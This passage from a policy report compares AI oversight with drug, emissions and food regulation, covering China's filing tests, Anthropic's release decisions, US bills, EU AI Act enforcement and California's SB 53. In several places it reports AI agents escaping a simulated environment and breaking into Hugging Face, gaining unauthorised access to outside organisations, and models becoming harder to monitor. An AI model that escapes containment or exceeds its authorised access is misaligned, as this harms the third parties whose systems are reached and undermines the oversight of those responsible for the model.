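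Other features of the drug industry are harder to reproduce. A regulator who approves a drug knows which molecule it has approved, but a model can change after approval. The developer may train it further, or a customer may connect it to new tools, and either could add a dangerous ability. Requiring a new approval for every change would stop routine updates, but never requiring one would soon leave the regulator with an approval for a version that nobody was using.

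The regulator must also know whom it is regulating. This is easy at the frontier, where a few large companies dominate, but harder with the many organisations that adapt or deploy other companies' models. Those organisations also often lack the money, expertise or access to test the models properly. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may only be feasible in an industry with few firms.

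AI fits worst with the assumption about measurement. Drug testers know to look for liver damage, for example, and have decades of data on how often it occurs and what follows. Nobody can list all the possible harms from AI, let alone estimate how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. This gap is more serious for some hazards than for others. Testers can watch a model break into a mock network, so approval regulation suits hacking better than it suits loss of human control.

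A veto also does little if the regulator can't confirm that the tests took place. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce examines AI developers. Even drug oversight weakens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

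A model can be dangerous before its release, because thieves could copy it or it could do damage by itself, whereas an abandoned drug on a laboratory shelf harms hardly anyone. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The nearest equivalent to the FDA's 30-day wait would be a check before a large training run, which Carpenter and Ezell raise as a possibility, or before the developer's own staff start using the model.

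They present all this as an argument for care, and say that future policy or industry changes could supply the missing conditions. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable, arguing that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI once they have taken several preparatory steps. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. These devices are a limited precedent for general-purpose models, which have no single stated purpose to be tested against, unlike a device that reads X-rays.

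### China's filing tests

China already makes permission to launch depend partly on a test. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the internet regulator any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and in practice they cannot launch it until the regulator accepts the filing. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, now sets the tests. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, invasion of privacy and, for services such as medical advice, gross inaccuracy.

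| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third test covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The standard therefore limits refusing too much as well as refusing too little, as a rule on behaviour often needs to. Only the 90% mark is in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard as a whole is formally a recommendation. Its translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear how far officials can enforce the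 stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

If a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of acceptable answers is about 88% to 92%. The next table shows how often models of different quality would pass with the minimum sample size, if the questions are independent.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing on 1,000 questions | True refusal rate | Chance of passing on 300 questions |
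|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 92% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% | 93% | 10% |
| 90% | 53% | 95% | 57% |
| 91% | 88% | 96% | 85% |
| 92% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

The samples are therefore large enough to catch a model well below the required score, but one slightly below it has a fair chance of passing. If a company whose model has a true score of 89% can draw three fresh samples, it has a 43% chance of passing at least once. A regulator also needs to know about the failed attempts, which is one reason drug trials are registered.

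A model can also pass on its average score while failing every question about some risks. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 each on separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 on each. A model that answered all of these unacceptably, and every other question acceptably, would score about 92.5% and almost certainly pass. Separate pass marks for each risk would prevent this, but 25 questions are too few to measure any one risk precisely, so the samples would have to be larger.

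The larger limit is that the test covers only the content of the model's answers, mostly material that the Chinese state or the law forbids. The assessors don't measure how much a model could help a skilled attacker, so a model with advanced hacking ability could still pass. The pass rate also doesn't show how often the model gives bad answers in ordinary use, because the questions target known risks.

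Two provisions deal with problems that Carpenter and Ezell raise. Assessors must update the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on them, and a company must repeat its safety assessment after any important update to the model. The second provision accounts for changes to the product but relies on the company to assess itself. Publishing the numbers also lets a developer rehearse most of the test, which it cannot do with the classified American benchmark. In 2024, before the standard, the Financial Times reported that one company had failed its first review without learning clearly why and had taken months to pass.

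### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

In the United States, developers have mostly made release decisions themselves. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%.

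Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable, and that five times would be a significant danger. The result was just inside the acceptable range, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released the model on 22 May with the stronger safeguards, which included tighter protection of the model's weights and software to block answers about such weapons.

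Anthropic had placed the burden of proof on itself, so it applied safeguards because the model's ability was in doubt. The case shows that a release decision need not be a plain yes or no, since the company could accept that doubt once it had limited what users could do with the model.

However, Anthropic wrote the threshold, helped to design the tests and judged the result. A company can also rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a version that dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. A threshold in law would be harder for a developer to change.

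### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release because it was too good at hacking. In one test, Anthropic asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

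Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Drug regulators restrict access in a comparable way. The FDA eventually approved thalidomide in 1998, for a complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients all registered. However, no regulator imposed the conditions on Mythos, and Anthropic said its own policy did not require them either. The most cautious major release to date therefore depended on the company's discretion rather than on a threshold fixed in advance.

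AISI published its own tests of the model six days later. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, but even a 7% rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and did not claim that it could defeat good defences.

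Financial regulators had no power over the model, so they turned to the banks that attackers might target. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting in Washington that week. British financial regulators held talks with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey publicly described the model as a serious new risk. An evaluation can be useful even to regulators who cannot block a model's release, because banks can strengthen their systems whoever controls the model.

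The restriction gave Anthropic less time than it may have hoped for. Within weeks the company was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside contractor. By the end of April AISI had also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which paying customers could already use, performed about as well as Anthropic's model on AISI's hacking tests. A developer cannot contain an ability by restricting its own model when rivals are about to sell the same ability, and this is the best practical argument for a rule that binds all developers.

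Such a rule also gives officials power they may misuse. According to the Wall Street Journal, the White House objected in April to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Neither this objection nor the export controls of June were based on a published standard.

### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An earlier bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have put the Department of Energy in charge of compulsory testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The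 newer proposals differ mainly in who tests and who has to prove what. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, is the fourth in the table.

| Proposal | Who tests | What decides release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
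| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The developer may proceed unless the government blocks the model; there is no binding federal safety standard |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The developer may proceed unless the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His bill is the closest to the drug law of 1962, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called for independent monitoring, arguing that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. Hashim and colleagues observe that his bill would in effect make the Trump administration's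 current practice official. That would have some value even for developers, who now face something like a licensing requirement without a statute behind it.

The SAFE AI Act would also require the developer to satisfy the government, but the government would do the testing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) sets out the sponsors' plan. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Evaluators would test models before the developer deployed them internally and before release, so the bill would cover part of the period that a check at release would miss. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

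Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If METR's time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that period. Even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, they would grow sixfold. Standards that officials drafted at the start could be out of date before they took effect.

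The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill to make developers more transparent. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of that version, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on it and disclose incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

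Anthropic's draft would demand the most of the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The draft is closer to the 1906 law than to the 1962 law, although it would let the government act before anyone was hurt.

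### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof affects the decision only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an approval law requires the developer to show that the probability of danger is below 5%, and a court-based law requires the government to show that it is above 50%. In the earlier example, a high score left a probability of 79% or 92%, depending on the testers' skill, so both laws would block release. A low score from skilled testers left 2.5%, so both would allow it. A low score from careless testers left 15%, so the approval law would block release and the court-based law would allow it. The outcomes would differ in the same way for any probability between 5% and 50%.

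The best reason to place the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds most of the evidence and can produce more. It has the model, the training records and the staff who know both. If doubt counts against release, the developer gains by testing thoroughly. Carpenter and Ezell find this effect in models of approval regulation, where companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. If the government has to prove danger, a careless test protects the developer better than a thorough one, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for testing.

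Developers can fairly reply that nobody can prove a model is harmless, so a strict regulator could always ask for one more test. Officials also have reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost while a safe model waits for approval. Drug regulators reduce this problem by weighing a drug's benefits for its patients against its risks, which is much harder to do for a model with millions of uses. Requiring approval could also protect established companies, which can afford long reviews more easily than newcomers.

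These costs make a lighter rule attractive. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, supporters of the July bill argued that it would spare smaller innovators unnecessary federal red tape by applying its duties only to developers that invest heavily in AI. Regular audits would also give officials the evidence they need to intervene. But without a federal safety standard to apply, an auditor may only be able to confirm that a company followed its own framework. An official who then wanted to block the model would have to define unacceptable danger during a dispute.

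A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for more than that. In the letter, published by coalition member ARI (2026), the groups call for binding government standards and for independent evaluators to examine models before deployment. Placing government testers inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its own assessor. But the government would then be responsible for the quality of the tests, and would need enough skilled staff to draw out each model's abilities on schedule. If the testing fell short, a low score would carry official authority even though it was not good evidence of the model's abilities.

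After the June export controls, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. A court would protect every developer against arbitrary orders, including developers the administration dislikes. It is much less clear that the government should have to show that a catastrophe is *imminent*. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the harm may come a year later, from a person nobody has identified, so officials could have excellent evidence of what the model can do but none of when the harm would occur. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also expects evaluators who certify themselves to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits, which would weaken the evidence in court. Hashim says the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording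 on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

A law can protect companies from arbitrary decisions and still make them carry the burden of proof. When the FDA refuses a drug, it must give its reasons and offer the company a hearing, and the company can then go to court, but the company still has to show that the drug is safe and effective. An AI law could do the same, with published standards and a short deadline for the regulator's answer. It would also have to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't answer in time. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 puts officials in the position Kelsey was in with her 60 days, except that they cannot restart the count.

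## Checking whether developers comply

Once a model is on sale, officials need to know whether its developer is meeting its legal duties, many of which are too vague to enforce as written. A law can require a power company to limit pollution, or an AI developer to reduce "systemic risks", but a court can't punish a breach until somebody establishes how much the plant emitted or how the model behaved. Regulators in several other fields have used instruments to collect that evidence.

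### Four instruments and the laws behind them

In 1990 the US Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit, to reduce acid rain. The owner of each station had to hold one allowance for every ton and could trade allowances with other owners, so hiding a ton saved money. Congress therefore required continuous monitors in the smokestacks. At least every 15 minutes, a monitor measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas up the stack. The hourly emissions are

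E = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × C × Q,

where E is in pounds per hour, C is the concentration in parts per million and Q is the flow in cubic feet per hour. At 500 parts per million and 60 million cubic feet an hour, a stack emits 4,980 pounds, or about 2.5 tons, every hour.

The owner runs the monitor, but the EPA requires the owner to calibrate it daily and regularly compare it with a second set of instruments. If a monitor is out of service for long, the owner must report high values for the missing period, so switching it off uses up more allowances. An owner with too few allowances paid a penalty of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, when an allowance often cost less than $200, and also had the shortfall deducted from the next year's supply. Almost every owner complied. Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, though other pollution rules and cheap natural gas caused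 part of the later decline.

US fuel-economy law, which dates from 1975, sets an average that each manufacturer's new cars must reach. The EPA prescribes the test. A driver runs the car on a dynamometer through two fixed sequences of speeds, one for city driving and one for highway driving, and technicians calculate the fuel used from the carbon in the exhaust. The combined figure is 1/(0.55/city + 0.45/highway), so a car that gets 20 miles per gallon in the city and 30 on the highway scores 23.5. Manufacturers do most of the testing themselves, and some have abused this. The EPA repeats a sample of the tests in its own laboratory.

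A manufacturer that missed the fuel economy standard originally owed $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. A shortfall of 2 miles per gallon on 100,000 cars cost $10 million. New vehicles averaged about 13 miles per gallon in 1975 and 22 in 1987, partly because fuel had become expensive. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty to zero, although laboratories can measure a car's fuel economy as precisely as before.

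Oil and gas companies used to estimate their methane leaks by counting equipment and multiplying by standard leak rates, which misses the rare enormous leak. Satellites can detect such leaks because methane absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight. Analysts add up the excess methane in a plume and estimate the leak rate as

Q = M × U / L,

where M is the mass of methane, U is the effective wind speed and L is the length of the plume. A plume 2 kilometres long that contains 1,000 kilograms, in a wind of 3 metres per second, implies a leak of 1.5 kilograms a second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. If the wind estimate is 30% too high, so is the leak rate. The method is therefore better at finding the responsible site than at setting an exact fine.

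Satellite images alone have had less effect than Steinhardt's example of repairs within days suggests. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2024 that only about 1% of its satellite methane alerts to governments and companies had led to a substantive response. A year later the figure was 12%. The EU's 2024 methane regulation adds a legal duty for importers, because the EU cannot fine the owners of foreign wells. As adopted, the regulation requires importers to show from 2027 that suppliers under newer contracts measure and verify their emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's. From 2030, the methane emitted in producing the fuel must be below a limit. It is too early to judge the results.

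The first evidence of a food poisoning outbreak comes from the victims. In September 2013, American health agencies began to sequence the genome of *Listeria*, a bacterium that can kill elderly people and newborns, from nearly every patient they knew of. If the bacteria from two patients in different states differ in only a few of their roughly three million DNA letters, the patients probably caught them from the same source. Investigators then look for matching bacteria in food and factories, and check what the patients ate.

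| | Year before sequencing | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of related cases found | 14 | 19 | 21 |
| Median patients per cluster | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Outbreaks traced to a food | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Patients linked to a food | 6 | 16 | 93 |

One large outbreak can dominate the last row, so the number of outbreaks traced is the better guide. In 2015, sequencing helped link ten patients, some of whom had fallen ill as early as 2010, to ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell. Under US law, selling contaminated food is an offence even if the seller did not intend to. Blue Bell pleaded guilty in 2020 and agreed to pay $19.35 million.

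Each of these regulators relies on a standard procedure, although the methane calculation is less settled than the others. A firm therefore cannot dismiss a bad result by arguing that another method would have given a better one. Each result can also be traced to a firm that must answer for it, whether the stack owner, carmaker, importer or food producer.

The cases differ more in who controls the data. A food company cannot influence a patient's blood sample, and an oil company cannot edit a satellite image. Power companies and carmakers produce most of their own data, but the regulator wrote the procedure and checks some of the results. A firm can therefore take its own measurements if the regulator controls the method.

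### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate each model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft.

A protocol becomes standard when many laboratories have used it unchanged for some time, but the state of the art in AI testing changes within months. A developer could therefore use a standard protocol and still fail the requirement that it reflect the state of the art, or the reverse. Under the Act, European standards bodies are expected to settle the protocols eventually. Until then, developers can follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July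 2025.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework covering at least four hazards: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It must define tiers of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. Before release, it must report its evaluations to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and must normally let outside evaluators test the model. It must also report incidents, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

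*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not. A company that does not sign must prove its compliance another way and can expect more questions. Signatories still have a lot of freedom. For example, they must test for loss of control, but they choose the tasks, the computing budget and the boundaries between tiers.

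### From a question to a fine

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and the developer discuss the developer's practices (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). If these discussions aren't enough, the Commission can use stronger powers.

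| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents, test results and explanations | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or mitigation, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
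| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which includes refusing information or access |

The Commission can order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that can discredit the evaluation can therefore challenge the order. A developer can also end a case early by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

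A contested case may take about two years, judging by one under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in two years, so a fine on that timetable would come long after customers had moved to a newer product.

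*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission to take interim measures in an emergency, such as keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. These measures require initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### Access to the model

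Under the same regulation, a Commission decision demanding access to a model must specify the technical means, the conditions and a deadline. Besides an ordinary interface for sending questions and reading answers, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

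Access to the weights makes a large difference to what testers can elicit from a model, because they can train it further. This may stop it refusing requests or bring out an ability that prompts alone did not. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for the speed of access, since a developer could otherwise prevent a proper test by throttling the connection. An automated test of 300,000 requests takes about three and a half days at one request a second, but almost seven months at one a minute.

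The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the inspectors do. A developer that kept the inspectors' questions could train its next model on them, or work out which hazards worried the Commission. But companies use logs for purposes such as detecting theft, and without them a developer would find it harder to check a result it disputed. The regulation partly addresses these concerns by allowing the Commission to restrict logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and by making the inspectors follow security protocols of their own.

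A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It receives the documents behind those findings with confidential parts removed, and a few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted versions. American developers have no comparable right to see how the NSA scored their models.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned by working with the companies. For example, OpenAI paid for the computing credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California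 is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission can avoid a lengthy search by appointing members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts it named in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's own capacity is modest. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

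### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the EU. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative and says the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

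Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Others received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

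In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to press reports summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

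Another case exposed a weakness in incident reporting. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but had filed no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

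The EU AI Act requires developers to report only "serious" incidents and doesn't make clear which incidents qualify. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the word narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that later ones may not be. The developer first decides whether an incident is serious, and officials can review that decision only if they learn of the incident. They learned the details of the RubyGems incident from outsiders.

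In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has moved more slowly than that warning suggests. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

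### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run to its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. Lawyers also note that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

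That exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI's agents reached real systems, but by escaping from a simulated environment. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial outside the laboratory. The Commission could argue that the escape made the exercise a real-world test, and the company could answer that nobody had planned one.

A better argument for the Commission is that some of the Act's duties clearly begin before a model is sold. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which may be months before release. The legislators therefore meant the Act to apply to some extent before sale, but they may not have meant it to regulate how a company runs its internal experiments.

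According to Stanciuc, the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then depend on whether the developer had foreseen that its agents might escape and had taken reasonable precautions. Its own test results and security records could help to establish this. If the developer had already released the model that escaped, an exemption for work before release would be much harder to invoke.

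Even if the Commission wins this argument, it cannot use its strongest measure, a recall, on a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He would rather see regulators enforce the promises in the Code, such as the one to reassess risks after a serious incident, and clarify which precautions they can require. One such precaution might be cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

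### California's SB 53

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of frontier developers, as Lawfare recounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts. Their 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The resulting law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its drafters removed a provision that would have let the attorney general revise key definitions, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*, so only the legislature can change them.

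California requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow it. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. California's law thus explicitly covers some of the pre-release activity that European lawyers are arguing about.

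Its definition of an incident is much narrower. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might fit neither category. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

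*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, defends the basic design, arguing that developers hold much of the expertise. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also recommends stronger evaluation capacity in California and fuller information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one now at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the office that receives California's incident reports.

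*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law favours ARI's view. Although the state receives reports and can sue, SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model. California therefore still has to build a way to verify compliance. In 2026 its legislature passed another bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

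An accusation against OpenAI in September shows how enforcement can work without such access. In May OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four hazards, the same four as in the EU's Code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

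OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different company policy, the Preparedness Framework, the source of Astra's "critical" rating for hacking. But the Midas Project says this policy has no assessment of loss of control, the hazard that the summer's incidents had made most pressing. No court has ruled on the allegation, but anyone can easily check it by comparing the published promise with the published reports.

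The watchdog could make its case only because OpenAI had promised something specific. If the framework had promised only to "assess risks appropriately", the watchdog could not have found missing tiers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Unless the state sets a minimum level of detail, developers can respond to cases like this by writing vaguer frameworks.

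### Who defines the measurement

The EU has far more power than California to check what a developer reports, but under both laws the developer chooses most of its own tests.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, within the Code's requirements | The developer |
| Officials' access to the model | Can extend to the weights | No right of access |
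| Risks before release | Disputed | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| Power to stop a model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Suppose two developers each promise to add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. One allows a single attempt at each task, while the other allows five and counts the task as complete if any succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score about 20% with the first developer and 67% with the second. Only the second would have to add safeguards, but both could be following their own frameworks, so California would have no case against either. The AI Office could argue that the first developer's method fell short of the state of the art, but a court would then have to decide which side's experts were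 right.

A fixed procedure would make this kind of dispute much easier to settle. Suppose a developer reports a score of 20% on 300 independent tasks, and inspectors who follow the same procedure get 30% on 300 comparable ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8/300 + 0.3 × 0.7/300),

or about 3.5 percentage points. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap of 10 points would arise by chance less than once in 200 comparisons, so the developer would have to explain it. If the inspectors had used different prompts, tools or computing budgets, the same gap would be no evidence of misreporting, because better elicitation could account for all of it.

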